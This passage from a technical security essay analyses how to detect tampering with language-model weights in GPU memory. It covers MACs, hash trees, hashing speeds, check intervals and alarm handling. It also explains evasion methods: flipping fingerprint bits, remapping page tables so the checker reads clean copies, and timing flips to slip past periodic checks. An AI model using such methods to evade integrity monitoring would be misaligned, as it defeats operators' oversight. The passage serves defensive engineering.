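Small size gives less protection against newer attacks. At the rate of the first GPU attack, 16 flips per gigabyte, 5 KB has about one chance in 13,000 of containing a flippable bit. At GPUThor's rates, with error correction off, the chance is about 40% on an RTX A6000 and about 80% on an A5000. These estimates assume that the flippable bits are spread evenly.

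Most of those flips would not help an attacker hide a change in the weights, though. Nearly all of the 5 KB is lookup tables, and a flip in a table changes the recomputed fingerprint and raises a false alarm. An attacker could use these false alarms to force repeated reloads.

To hide a change, the attacker has to change the stored fingerprint too, which is a single byte per layer. The 255 possible wrong values of a weight byte in a hashed layer produce 255 different wrong fingerprints, eight of which differ from the stored one in a single bit. An attacker who can choose among the wrong values, knows which fingerprint each produces and can flip the right bit of the stored byte would therefore pass the check. On an A6000, only about one byte in 9,000 contains a flippable bit. The conclusion is roughly right against an attacker who can only flip bits and cannot get the secrets placed in a weak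 part of memory, though more because of what the secrets contain than because of their total size.

The claim fails against an attacker who can read memory, for instance with the administrator rights that Lin and colleagues gained. HASHTAG relies on secrecy, and a secret's small size does not stop such an attacker from reading it. The claim also conflicts with Javaheripi and Koushanfar's own assumption, elsewhere in the paper, that the attacker has "full control over the DRAM" and can choose where bits flip and how many. Such an attacker could choose to flip bits in the fingerprint.

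With a MAC, only the key has to stay secret, so a key for a large model belongs in the CPU's protected virtual machine or in dedicated hardware rather than in ordinary memory. A 16-byte key is also an even smaller target for bit flips, and flipping one of its bits would only make every tag check fail.

### Misleading the checker

Even if the reference values are correct and the key is safe, the checker still reads the weights through the GPU's page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. An attacker who controls the page tables also controls which data the checker reads.

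For example, the weights of a layer may occupy page 7 of a program's address space, which the page table maps to physical page 100. The attacker leaves the correct weights there and puts an altered copy in physical page 900. Page 7 still maps to physical page 100 for the checker, but it now maps to 900 for inference. Every tag matches, yet the model runs on altered weights. Including the segment's address in the MAC doesn't help, because both programs use the same address, page 7.

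This deception takes almost no memory because the attacker needs clean copies only of the pages that contain altered weights. For 50 flips in 50 different 4,096-byte pages, the copies take up about 205 KB, even if the model fills nearly all of the card's memory.

An operator can make the deception harder in several ways, none of which is complete:

- The inference program can run the check itself, on the same addresses that it is about to use. The attacker then has to switch the page table between the check and the use, over and over, instead of setting up two views once.
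- A CPU in a protected virtual machine can send a new random key for each check and ask for a MAC under that key. This prevents the GPU from sending back a stored answer without reading anything. The CPU needs its own correct copy of the weights to compute the expected answer, and a right answer shows only that the GPU can read the correct weights somewhere.
- In confidential mode the driver encrypts and authenticates the commands that write page table entries, as Gu and colleagues found by tracing the H100's driver. A hostile host therefore cannot forge such a command. A bit flip inside GPU memory involves no command, so this protection would not detect it.

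The checking program is also stored in memory, so it can be attacked through its code, like the compiled models mentioned earlier. A bit flip in the instruction that compares two tags could make every check pass. Attestation of the virtual machine can cover the checking program as it was at startup. To detect later changes, an operator can occasionally give the checker a deliberately corrupted segment and confirm that the checker rejects it.

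Failed checks must also be reported outside the machine. Confidential computing does not protect against denial of service, so a hostile host can block any message from the virtual machine. If the system reports only failures, it will look healthy when the host blocks those reports. Whoever monitors it should therefore expect regular signed reports of success and treat a missing one as a failure.

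All of these measures reduce the amount of software that the operator has to trust, but the operator still has to trust some. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel write that current hardware does not offer tamper-proof verification on GPUs, and they expect a future extension of TDX to provide it.

### What a matching tag does not show

Even with an honest checker, a matching tag shows only that certain bytes were in memory at a certain time. It does not show that the model's computation used those bytes, that the arithmetic was correct or that the answer a user received came from this model. For example, a provider could keep an authenticated copy of a large model in memory but answer requests with a smaller one.

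Cryptographic proofs of inference address this gap. Both sides first agree on a commitment to the weights, a short value such as the root of a hash tree, which the developer can sign like any other hash. The server then returns its answer with a proof that the answer follows from the committed weights and the user's input. In the strongest version, the proof covers every step of the calculation, so if a flipped bit in one weight changed the answer, the server would have only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof for it.

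Such proofs are slow to make. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the typical overhead at 1,000 times the original computation or more. They cite zkLLM, a system that needs around 15 minutes to prove one inference by a language model of up to 13 billion parameters.

Their own method takes milliseconds because it checks only a sample. The server commits to every activation, meaning every intermediate value in the network. The client picks a random value in the output and asks for it together with the values in the layer before that feed into it. It then checks

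a_j = φ(Σ w_ij · a_i)

where a_j is the chosen value, a_i are the values that feed into it, w_ij are the correct weights and φ is a fixed function. Next the client picks one of the a_i at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. When Anchuri and colleagues compared models that behave very differently, using image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, the test never failed to tell them apart.

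This works well against a provider who substitutes another model, as it was designed to, but it is much weaker against bit flips. If a server runs correctly on weights with one flipped bit, only one activation in the affected layer breaks the equation, because all later activations are computed correctly from it. In a fully connected network whose layers each have 4,096 values, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through that activation. The client would need about 19,000 paths to find it with 99% probability. A hash of the segment would detect the same flip by reading 4,096 bytes once.

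Anchuri and colleagues also describe a protocol for two servers, at least one of which is honest. If their answers differ, the client can work out which is right in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the model's size. This protocol suits bit flips better, since flips in one machine's memory don't affect the other's weights. But both servers have to produce exactly the same numbers when nothing is wrong, and GPUs often don't, because they can add floating-point numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding.

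## What does it cost to rehash billions of parameters?

The simplest way to check every weight of a running model is to make a separate pass over memory while the server keeps answering requests. The overhead is very small if the pass runs once a minute on the GPU that holds the weights, but large if it runs for every token or if the server must first copy the weights to a CPU.

### Time and bandwidth

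Suppose a card holds M bytes of weights, reads its memory at B bytes per second and hashes at H bytes per second. The slower of the two speeds determines how long a pass takes:

T = M / min(B, H)

If the pass runs once every I seconds, it uses this share of the card's memory bandwidth:

s = M / (B · I)

A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 GB. An H100 reads its memory at a little over 3 TB/s, so if hashing keeps up, the time for one pass, T, is 70 / 3,000 seconds, or about 23 ms. With one pass a minute, the share of memory bandwidth used, s, is 70 / (3,000 × 60), or about 0.04%.

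If hashing is slower than memory, the pass takes longer but still reads the same 70 GB, so s stays the same. At H = 1 TB/s, the pass takes 70 ms and leaves two-thirds of the memory bandwidth free, but it keeps the card's arithmetic units busy for 0.12% of each minute. That is three times the share of bandwidth, so an operator has to watch T/I as well as s.

A model split across several cards takes no longer to check than one that fits on a single card, because each card can hash its own part at the same time. A 700 GB model on ten cards takes the same 23 ms as a 70 GB model on one. M can't exceed a card's memory, and an H100 can read all 80 GB of its memory in about 24 ms.

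### Checking at every generation step

An ordinary language model reads all of its weights for each token, so at a memory bandwidth of 3 TB/s a 70 GB model can take at most 43 steps per second. Checking all the weights before every step doubles the weight traffic and lowers the limit to 21.

The check slightly less than doubles total traffic, because inference also reads a cache of intermediate values for each conversation. On an 80 GB card, 70 GB of weights leave at most 10 GB for the cache, so the check adds at least 87.5% to what a step reads. Serving several users in one step doesn't change this ratio much.

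When processing the user's prompt, the model reads its weights only once for many tokens and spends most of the time on arithmetic. A 1,000-token prompt takes about 140 trillion operations, counting one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. A card that sustains 1,000 trillion operations per second needs 140 ms, so a 23 ms check adds about 17% to the processing time.

Checking all the weights at every step adds the most relative overhead for mixture-of-experts models, because each token uses only a few of their sub-networks, or experts. Suppose a 70 GB model has 256 experts in each layer, uses 8 of them per token and has nearly all of its weights in the experts. One token then reads 1/32 of the weights, about 2.2 GB, in 0.7 ms, but a full check before the step would still read all 70 GB.

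The gap narrows when a server handles many tokens in one step, because different tokens use different experts. If b tokens choose their experts evenly and independently, the share of expert weights that the step reads is

1 − (1 − 8/256)^b

If tokens were routed to experts uniformly at random, one token would use 3% of the experts, 32 tokens would use 64% and 128 tokens would use 98%. In practice some experts are used more often than others, so the share probably rises more slowly.

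A checker can avoid most of this traffic by verifying only the experts that a step is about to use. That requires separate tags for each expert, and the check cannot start until the model has selected the experts. A flip in an unused expert does no harm until a token uses that expert, and the check would catch it then. A background pass once a minute reads 70 GB for either type of model, which takes 0.04% of the bandwidth.

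### From a chain to a tree

So far the arithmetic has assumed that hashing can use the whole GPU at once. A standard hash such as SHA-256 cannot do that on a single long input, because it works as a chain. It starts from a fixed value h(0) and computes

h(i) = f(h(i−1), m(i))

where m(i) is the i-th 64-byte block of the data and f is a fixed mixing function. Each step needs the result of the previous one. For 70 GB that means 1.1 billion steps in a row. In the ModelShield tests described earlier, a SHA-256 chain over a layer of 2.4 million weights took 164 ms, or about 14 MB per second. At that speed, hashing 70 GB would take 81 minutes.

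A hash tree, or Merkle tree, removes most of this dependence. For a model with four segments W1 to W4, the checker proceeds like this:

1. It hashes each segment separately, which gives a, b, c and d.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair: p = H(a‖b) and q = H(c‖d).
3. It repeats this until one hash is left, the root: r = H(p‖q).

Threads can hash the segments in parallel. With segments of 8,192 bytes, a 70 GB model has about 8.5 million of them, and each takes 129 steps of SHA-256. SHA-256 then combines the segment hashes in pairs over 24 levels, taking two steps per pair. The longest run of steps that must happen in order is therefore under 200, compared with 1.1 billion for the chain. Hashing the pairs adds less than 2% to the total work.

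The checker can also use the tree to locate damage. If a bit flips in W3, then c, q and r change, while a, b, d and p stay the same. The checker finds that r is wrong, compares p and q with their reference values, finds the mismatch in q, and then traces it to c. With 8.5 million segments, this takes 24 levels of two comparisons each. The server can then reload one segment of 8,192 bytes instead of the whole model.

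For this search the checker needs reference values for the whole tree, which take up 547 MB at 32 bytes per hash. They can be stored in ordinary memory, because the checker can recompute the root from them and compare it with a copy in protected memory. To check W3 alone, the checker needs only d, p and the root. For each segment of the 70 GB model, it needs 24 neighbouring hashes, or 768 bytes, and the root.

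A secure hash tree has to mark what each hash stands for. Otherwise an attacker might pass off a pair of hashes as a segment of weights, or change the order of the segments. BLAKE3 prevents this by giving its compression function each chunk's number and a flag that distinguishes data from pairs of hashes.

An operator who stores a tag for every segment in protected memory, or who uses a MAC, doesn't need the tree. The tags in a flat list can be checked in parallel just as well, and a mismatch directly identifies the damaged segment.

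### Hashing on a CPU

A key is easier to protect on a CPU, but the weights are in GPU memory and have to cross the link between the two chips before the CPU can check them. Spoczynski and Melara put the speed of PCIe 5.0, the usual link in recent servers, at 32 GB/s, which looks too low for a full-width connection. Sixteen lanes at 32 billion transfers per second carry about 63 GB/s in each direction, so moving 70 GB of weights takes 1.1 seconds, nearly 50 times as long as the GPU needs to read them. One pass a minute uses 1.9% of the link's capacity in that direction.

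The CPU also has to hash what arrives. At the 2 GB/s per core assumed in earlier examples, one core takes 35 seconds to hash 70 GB with SHA-256, and about 32 cores would be needed to keep up with the link. These cores can work in parallel only if the operator splits the weights into segments.

BLAKE3 is much faster than SHA-256 because it hashes its 1,024-byte chunks in parallel. *BLAKE3* (O'Connor, Aumasson and colleagues, 2020) reports 12 times the speed of SHA-256 on one thread of an Intel server processor, which works out at roughly 6 GB/s against 0.5 GB/s. Throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of threads up to 16, then levelled off because the memory could not deliver data any faster. Sixteen threads would give somewhat less than 100 GB/s, so for BLAKE3 the link to the GPU is the bottleneck.

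BLAKE3's 12-fold lead over SHA-256 depends on the processor. The one in that test lacks the SHA-256 instructions that newer Intel and AMD chips have. Against a core that uses those instructions to run SHA-256 at 2 GB/s, the lead shrinks to about threefold. *Performance Evaluation of Hashing Algorithms on Commodity Hardware* (2024), by other researchers, also found BLAKE3 ahead, but described the throughput of SHA-256 and SHA-512 as only "slightly lower".

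BLAKE3's keyed mode takes no extra time, so an operator who chooses BLAKE3 has no performance reason to leave out the key.

Polynomial MACs can be faster still. GMAC needs one multiplication in its 128-bit field for every 16 bytes, which a CPU builds from three or four smaller carry-less multiplications. A 4 GHz core that completes one of these smaller multiplications per cycle can process at most 16 to 21 GB/s, but recent server chips can do several at once. Poly1305 uses ordinary integer multiplication and typically reaches several gigabytes per second per core. The fastest non-cryptographic hashes, such as XXH3, run at around 30 GB/s on a desktop core, about as fast as the core can read memory, but they offer no protection against an attacker who knows the scheme. On a server, the link would limit all of these functions to 63 GB/s.

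### Hashing on the GPU

Password-guessing software shows roughly how fast a GPU can compute SHA-256 without reading data from memory. In hashcat's *ASUS TUF Gaming Edition RTX 4090*, a benchmark of one such program, the consumer card computes about 22 billion short hashes per second. Each hash covers one 64-byte block, so this is equivalent to 1.4 TB/s. That is an upper limit for hashing weights, because the program generates its guesses on the chip and skips some steps that a general hash needs.

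The RTX 4090 can perform about 41 trillion simple integer operations per second, so SHA-256 uses roughly 29 of them per byte. An H100 can perform about 30 trillion per second, so it could hash about 1 TB/s if it also needs 29 per byte. Its memory is three times as fast. A SHA-256 pass over 70 GB would therefore take at least 70 ms, compared with 23 ms to read the same data from memory. If the server ran that pass before every generation step, its limit would fall from 43 steps per second to about 11.

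Polynomial MACs suit a GPU better in principle. By a rough count, Poly1305 needs perhaps four or five instructions per byte, which would let an H100 hash data as fast as it can read it. This remains an estimate because nobody seems to have published GPU timings for Poly1305 or GMAC over model weights. In the ModelShield tests, chained xxHash, which is non-cryptographic, ran 6 to 31 times as fast as chained SHA-256 on the same GPU.

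NVIDIA publishes the highest measured speeds for cryptographic hashes. Its cuPQC library hashes 8 KB messages, a realistic size for segments of weights, at 388 to 891 GB/s on an RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, depending on the function (SHA-2, SHA-3 or SHAKE, a relative of SHA-3). NVIDIA says this is 14 to 103 times the speed of a server CPU running 32 threads. At these speeds, one pass over 70 GB takes 79 to 180 ms, or 0.13% to 0.30% of a minute.

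A GPU needs plenty of data at once to run efficiently. The same page gives timings for hash trees built with Poseidon 2, a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs. A tree over 34 MB takes 0.84 ms, about 40 GB/s, and a tree over 2.1 GB takes 11.5 ms, about 187 GB/s. A checker that hashes one small layer at a time would presumably also process fewer bytes per second.

The most useful test on real models is in *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), which checks models and datasets after they arrive in GPU memory, so that fast loading methods can bypass the CPU. *Sentry* assumes that attackers act before the weights reach the GPU, so it does not consider bit flips on a running server. However, it hashes the weights in GPU memory, and a server could repeat this at any time.

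Sentry divides the weights into 8,192-byte blocks, gives each thread one block to hash, and then combines the results in a tree. PyTorch, the software that most developers use to run models, scatters a model's layers across GPU memory. Gan and Ghodsi therefore compared three ways of reading them:

- **Copying all layers into one continuous stretch first.** This takes as much extra memory as the model itself, which a server whose memory is nearly full cannot spare.
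- **Hashing each layer separately.** This adds about 0.6% to memory for the largest model tested and gives a hash for every layer. It is slow for models with many small layers. ResNet152, with 932 weight tensors, took longer than VGG19, which has more than twice as many weights in 38 tensors.
- **Hashing in place.** A lookup table tells each thread where its block starts, so the threads can work on all layers together. This was the fastest method in most tests and added the same 0.6% to memory.

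The largest model was GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion parameters. According to Gan and Ghodsi in the slides for their talk, hashing it with SHA-3 on a CPU took 26 seconds. In-place hashing on an RTX A6000 was 269 times as fast, which makes about 97 ms. (The slides give 296 instead of 269, probably a slip in the order of the digits.)

The hashing speed was probably about 67 GB/s. The model size that Gan and Ghodsi list, 8,623 MB, would make it about 89 GB/s, but that size looks wrong because 1.6 billion weights of four bytes each take up only 6.4 GB. They also list the same size, 1,077 MB, for GPT2 and VGG19, although VGG19 has 15% more weights, and every listed size is close to a power of two. The sizes are probably those of rounded-up buffers.

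That is only 9% of the card's 768 GB/s memory bandwidth. One likely reason is that each of Sentry's threads reads from a different block. GPUs run threads in groups of 32 and read memory most efficiently when the threads in a group read neighbouring addresses.

For SHA-256, Gan and Ghodsi report speed-ups over the CPU of up to 30 times on the A6000 and 52 times on an A100. These are smaller than for SHA-3 because the CPU has special instructions for SHA-256. If the CPU hashed about 2 GB/s, the GPUs reached roughly 60 and 105 GB/s.

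The results compare like this for a 70 GB model, scaled in proportion to size:

| Method | Speed | Time for 70 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Reading alone, H100 | 3,000 GB/s | 23 ms |
| NVIDIA's library, RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 388 to 891 GB/s | 79 to 180 ms |
| Gan and Ghodsi, SHA-3, RTX A6000 | about 67 GB/s | 1.0 s |
| BLAKE3 on a CPU with 16 threads, weights sent from the GPU | 63 GB/s, limited by the link | 1.1 s |
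| SHA-256 on one CPU core | 2 GB/s | 35 s |
| SHA-3 on a CPU, as in the Sentry tests | about 0.25 GB/s | 4.7 minutes |

An A6000 has only 48 GB of memory, so its row shows only the speed, and one card could not make the whole pass. All of these timings are for a GPU that is not also running inference. A pass that competes with inference may take longer and may delay answers until it finishes. Splitting the pass into many short pieces avoids one long delay without adding to the total work.

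Hashing the weights as inference reads them would also save bandwidth. NVIDIA's library would allow this, because it is designed to let programmers call its hash functions from inside their own GPU programs. The hashing would still take about 29 operations per byte, while inference takes one multiply-add per token for each 8-bit weight. The segments would also have to follow the order in which the matrix multiplication reads the weights.

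Sentry also offers a lattice hash, which adds up the hashes of all blocks instead of combining them in a tree. Each hash is a list of 16-bit numbers, and the sum drops any carry beyond 16 bits. Threads can add their results in any order as they finish. If one layer changes, the checker can subtract that layer's old hash and add the new one. This is useful for fine-tuned models but not for a running server, whose weights shouldn't change.

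Sentry's version is also short, at 32 numbers, whereas the Facebook design it follows normally uses 1,024. Sums with so few numbers are much easier to forge than an ordinary 256-bit hash, so the tree is the better choice for weights.

### A millisecond per gigabyte?

Spoczynski and Melara, of Intel Labs, promise "sub-millisecond latency per gigabyte of model data" from their GPU framework. Taken literally, that means more than 1 TB/s, which would exceed NVIDIA's fastest figure and be at least 11 times as fast as Sentry on an A6000.

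Their paper contains no measurement to support the claim. Its "Performance Results" section is empty, and no figure, table or code listing gives a time or a speed for the framework. A later section on scaling describes speed trends without numbers, but it gives 100 to 1,000 models verified at once as the point at which the GPU is fully busy. For 100 models to fit on the 48 to 80 GB cards that Spoczynski and Melara mention, each would have to be smaller than 0.8 GB.

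The claim is not physically impossible. A data-centre GPU with 3 TB/s of memory bandwidth can read a gigabyte in a third of a millisecond, and by the estimate above an H100 might just reach 1 TB/s with SHA-256 if it did nothing else. Many smaller cards could not do it. An Intel Arc A770, for instance, reads memory at 560 GB/s, so it needs at least 1.8 ms just to read each gigabyte. Spoczynski and Melara write about optimizing for Intel's Xe architecture, which the Arc cards use, but don't name a card on which they ran the code.

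Some of their other figures are inconsistent. They write that the framework cuts the time for a 100 GB model "from minutes to seconds", but at under a millisecond per gigabyte it would take less than a tenth of a second. They estimate that a CPU needs 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each, or 1.4 to 2.8 GB/s. At that speed, 100 GB takes 36 to 72 seconds, not several minutes. They also count about 64 operations per 64-byte block of SHA-256, but 64 is the number of rounds, and each round takes many operations. The hashcat result implies nearly 30 times as many operations per block.

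The paper's abstract suggests running the hashes on matrix units such as Intel's XMX and NVIDIA's Tensor Cores. The code listings instead use ordinary 64-bit integer arithmetic, which suits SHA-384 better because the hash function consists largely of rotations, additions and exclusive-ors. One listing hashes two inputs side by side, but each input is still hashed as a single chain. Any speedup for one large model would have to come from the hash tree, which the paper only outlines.

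The example code for loading a model has a more serious problem. It reads the file from disk, hashes that copy on the GPU and marks the model as verified without comparing the hash with a reference value. The listing is abridged and includes an optional signature check, so the full code may make the comparison there. Even so, the program then reads the file again and loads the model from that second copy into CPU memory, so the weights that eventually reach the GPU are never checked. This leaves the gap between two reads described earlier, which the framework is supposed to close.

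## How often must the weights be checked?

Checking a 70 GB model once a minute uses almost none of a GPU's bandwidth, but the server may then run on altered weights for up to a minute before a check detects the change. This delay is the exposure, which an operator can measure in seconds or in the number of answers the server gives before detection.

### How long a change goes unnoticed

Suppose the checker starts a full pass every T seconds and each pass lasts D seconds. It then reads each segment once every T seconds, so if a bit flips at a random moment, the next read of its segment comes T/2 seconds later on average and T seconds later at most. If each segment has its own tag, the checker can raise the alarm right after that read. With a single hash over the whole model, it must wait until the pass ends, which delays the alarm by up to D more seconds.

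For T = 60 seconds and a 70 ms pass, the exposure averages 30 seconds and stays below 60.1 seconds. At the earlier limit of 43 generation steps per second, a server that handles 32 conversations at once generates about 41,000 tokens in 30 seconds, or roughly 80 answers of 500 tokens.

Reporting the results of checks adds delay. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) describes small devices that record a MAC-protected hash of their memory every T_M seconds, while a monitor collects the records every T_C seconds. A change goes unnoticed for (T_M + T_C)/2 on average and T_M + T_C at most. An example command in the paper by Spoczynski and Melara rechecks a model every 30 seconds. If a monitor collected those results once an hour, a change would go unnoticed for an average of 30 minutes and 15 seconds. A server should therefore report a failed check immediately instead of waiting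 for the next routine report.

### Why a periodic check leaves a gap

A passing check shows that a segment of the weights was correct when the checker read it. The model reads the segment from memory again later, and a bit may have flipped in between. Security researchers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Checking more often shortens the gap between the two reads, but some gap remains as long as the checker and the model read memory separately.

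Even checking the weights before every generation step leaves a gap in which they can be changed. If a checking pass takes 70 ms and the model starts when the pass ends, the segment checked first has been unguarded for 70 ms. A Rowhammer attack has to flip a bit between two refreshes of its memory row, which are 32 ms apart in GDDR6 memory according to Lin and colleagues. An attacker who already knows a weak cell therefore has time to flip its bit during the gap.

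Hashing on the GPU reduces the gap between checking the weights and using them, but doesn't eliminate it, because the model still reads memory a second time. Spoczynski and Melara write in some places that it eliminates the gap and in others that it reduces it. To close the gap, the processor has to copy a segment of the weights into on-chip memory, check that copy and compute from it. Some accelerator designs do this on every read.

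A check also misses any change that was undone before it ran. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) gives the example of electricity meters that prove their software correct once per billing cycle. An attacker can install software that reports false readings and restore the original just before the check. The paper proposes a small hardware unit that records when program memory was last written to. This record would not help against Rowhammer, which changes bits without writing to them.

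Bit flips are harder to undo than changes made by software, because a weak memory cell usually flips in only one direction. However, an attacker who can write to GPU memory can restore the old value. A crash can also remove the altered weights, since an uncorrectable memory error forces a reset, after which the server loads correct weights. The operator should therefore treat the time between the last check that found no changes and any unplanned restart as unchecked.

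### Holding answers back

The simplest way to reduce the exposure is to check more often, but halving the exposure doubles the work. With one pass a second, the average exposure would fall to half a second, and SHA-256 would keep an H100's arithmetic units busy about 7% of the time.

Alternatively, the server can hold each finished answer until a later check of all the weights has passed. If a flipped bit affected the answer and stays flipped, the check fails and the server discards the answer. The check must start after the answer is complete, because a check already under way may have read the affected segment before the bit flipped.

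If a server checks the weights once a second and each check takes 70 ms, an answer waits 0.57 seconds on average, and at most 1.07 seconds, for the next full check. Chat services usually show text while the model is still generating it. A server could delay every token by 1.1 seconds, so that the text starts later but still appears at the normal speed.

For agents, irreversible actions such as payments and sent emails matter most, and a server can run an extra checking pass just before each one. *ERASMUS* describes a similar variant that supplements scheduled measurements with a fresh one on request. On the small board that Carpent and colleagues used, measuring 10 MB of memory took 285.6 ms, while sending stored results took 0.015 ms. On an H100, 50 extra passes of 70 ms would add 3.5 seconds to a long task.

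Nobody seems to have published a software test of the rule that answers are held until a check passes. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds the rule into an accelerator, which keeps results on the chip until the data used to compute them have passed full authentication and discards the results if the check fails. Holding answers does not catch a change that an attacker undoes before the checker next reads the weights, and it does not help if the checker and the model read different copies.

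A server can also send answers immediately and recheck them if an alarm follows. It needs a log of each request, the answer and the time, and this log can be a privacy problem. The operator can feed the recorded answer through the correct model and look for tokens to which the model assigns a very low probability. This is a better test than running the request again, which may give a different answer even with correct weights because most services choose tokens partly at random. It is also faster, because the model can process all the tokens together. By the estimates in the previous section, 1,000 tokens take about 140 ms to process and at least 23 seconds to generate. Rechecking can't undo harm that has already happened, but the operator can use the results to decide which users to warn.

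### Sweeps and random samples

A checker can spread out its work by reading 1% of the segments at every generation step. A sweep reads the segments in a fixed order and covers all of them within 100 steps. The checker can instead draw a new random 1% at each step, independently of earlier draws. An altered segment then remains unread after k steps with probability 0.99^k, which first falls below 1% at k = 459.

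A third option, sweeping in a new random order each time, is almost as quick as a fixed sweep on average but has a longer worst case. For one lasting change at a random moment:

| Order of checks | Average steps until detection | Steps for 99% certainty | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sweep | 50.5 | 99 | 100 |
| New random order for each sweep | 58.8 | 161 | 199 |
| Independent random samples | 100 | 459 | no limit |

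If an attack alters m segments, the checker needs to find only one of them. When it reads a share p of the segments at each step, the chance of detection within k steps is about

- 1 − (1 − p·k)^m for a sweep, as long as p·k is at most 1;
- 1 − (1 − p)^(m·k) for independent samples.

With five altered segments and p = 1%, a sweep reaches 99% certainty after 61 steps and independent sampling after 92.

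Random sampling is efficient when the damage is widespread. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) uses it to test whether a storage service still has a customer's files. If 1% of a file's blocks are missing, checking 460 random blocks detects the loss with 99% probability, however large the file is. Bit-flip attacks alter a far smaller share of the data. In a 70 GB model, 50 flips change at most 50 of about 17 million 4,096-byte segments. To find a changed segment with 99% probability, the checker has to read almost 9% of the model, or 99% if there is only one flip.

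An attacker who can tell when the checker has read a segment can flip a bit in it just afterwards. Against a fixed sweep, this doubles the average exposure from about 50 steps to 100. Independent sampling also takes 100 steps on average to detect a change, whatever the attacker's timing, and its longest waits are much longer. Randomness helps only against changes that the attacker later undoes. A fixed sweep always misses a well-timed change that lasts 50 steps, but independent sampling catches it 39% of the time. If the attacker makes ten such changes, independent sampling catches at least one with a probability above 99%.

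*SMARM+* (Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon, 2026) builds on SMARM, an earlier scheme that checks a device's memory blocks in a secret random order. SMARM targets malware that fits in one block and moves to another each time the checker reads a block. The malware can learn how many blocks the checker has read but not which ones, and it escapes one full pass about 37% of the time. After seven passes, its chance of escaping all of them is below one in a thousand.

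The order has to stay secret, and storing it takes n·⌈log₂ n⌉ bits of protected storage for n blocks, or about 53 MB for 17 million blocks. One variant needs only a small, constant amount of storage because it computes each position with a cipher instead of looking it up.

A checker can also vary the time between passes. Carpent and colleagues derive each interval from a secret key, within a lower and an upper limit. If intervals are spread evenly between 20 and 100 seconds, an attacker who alters a weight right after a check and restores it 50 seconds later escapes 62.5% of the time. The same attacker would always escape a checker that ran exactly every 60 seconds. Changes shorter than the lower limit can still go undetected, so that limit should be small. For a model server, I would combine a steady sweep, which limits how long a lasting change can survive, with a small random sample at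 each step.

### Choosing the interval

For random faults, an operator can weigh the cost of checking against the harm from wrong answers. Let C be the cost of one pass, λ the number of harmful faults per second, r the number of answers per second and h the average harm of an answer computed from altered weights. The total cost per second is

C/T + λ·r·h·T/2

which is lowest at T = √(2C / (λ·r·h)).

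Suppose a GPU costs $3 an hour, checking the weights takes 70 ms, the server gives 2.75 answers per second and one harmful fault occurs per year. If a wrong answer does $1 of harm on average, the best interval between checks is about 37 seconds. At one cent of harm, it is about six minutes. These inputs are illustrative, but the best interval depends on the square root of the harm, so a hundredfold error in the harm changes the interval only tenfold.

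The formula does not work for an attacker, who may need only one answer and can choose when to act. If an attack needs many flips, a check must find an early flip before the attacker makes the last one. *Crossfire* estimated in 2025 that 25 consecutive flips would take hours, so a check every minute would leave plenty of time. But Lin and colleagues reached about one flip per second on an RTX A5000, and at that rate 25 flips take about 25 seconds. Hitting 25 chosen bits would take longer than hitting any 25, but an operator can no longer count on having hours to detect the attack. A one-flip attack such as SBFA has no earlier flip for a check to find.

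Error correction (ECC) slows attackers down considerably. Lin and colleagues caused uncorrectable errors about once an hour on an RTX A6000, and they estimate that an A5000 would have one every 20 minutes. Such an error stops the card before a periodic check can help, but the check is still useful against the rarer flips that ECC silently miscorrects.

For a chatbot whose answers people read before acting on them, one pass a minute seems reasonable, with an extra pass before any action that is hard to reverse. A vehicle controller needs much more frequent checks. At 108 km/h, a car would travel 900 metres under a faulty controller during an average exposure of 30 seconds.

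Such a controller should check its weights after every inference and send the steering or braking command only if they pass. This is feasible if the model is small. A 100 MB model takes 10 ms to hash at 10 GB/s, and the car travels 30 cm in that time. HASHTAG, the partial check by Javaheripi and Koushanfar, already runs with every inference on a small embedded board.

*FATCAT* (2026), a study of fault attacks on robots, found that one electromagnetic pulse during start-up can make a robot behave dangerously until someone shuts it down. It says a full check at every inference would be too slow and suggests checking in idle cycles, at set intervals or only in the layers most important for safety. Idle cycles are a poor choice for a moving vehicle, which may have none when a check matters most. Carpent and colleagues' scheme lets a busy device postpone a check to the end of a longer time window,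 but they warn that malware could keep aborting checks to avoid detection. A controller should therefore treat a check that hasn't finished by its deadline as a failure.

Splitting the check into small blocks also reduces delays to other tasks. When Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon tested a check that covers blocks in a secret order on small real-time devices, the other tasks ran almost on schedule with small blocks but were badly delayed with large ones.

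### After an alarm

Reloading the whole model, as HASHTAG advises, can take minutes if the model is large, and it destroys the evidence. With a tag for every segment, a server can do better:

1. It stops sending answers and reads the failed segment again. If the second read passes, the error probably arose in the transfer or the hash computation, and the stored weights may be fine.
2. If the segment fails again, the server saves a copy of it and writes correct weights, whose hash it has checked, to a different place in memory. In the old place, the same weak cell could flip again.
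3. It checks every other segment, because an attacker may have altered several.
4. It deletes the stored intermediate values of all open conversations. The model may have computed them from altered weights, and they would keep affecting its answers after the repair.
5. It marks every answer since the last clean check of each altered segment as suspect.

Sweeps also leave the operator fewer answers to review after an alarm. With a fixed sweep that checks 1% of the weights per step, the last clean check of the segment that failed was 100 steps before the alarm. With independent sampling at the same rate, it was about 200 steps before on average, so the operator has about twice as many answers to review. If an agent used the model, its saved files and notes also need review.

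Most alarms will probably come from stray faults. Rahaman and colleagues describe memory errors as ordinary in large groups of machines. Comparing the weights with the saved copy helps to tell these faults from an attack. In 8-bit weights, three random flips would all hit sign bits only once in 512 cases. Several flips close together are weaker evidence of an attack, since radiation can cause them too.

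With ECC on, the card's count of corrected errors can also help distinguish an attack from a stray fault. In the GPUThor experiments, about 490 bits flipped for every pair that landed in the same 16-byte chunk. An attacker who causes an uncorrectable error has therefore probably caused hundreds of corrected ones first, whereas a stray fault causes few. An attacker who mapped the weak cells earlier would cause fewer corrected errors.

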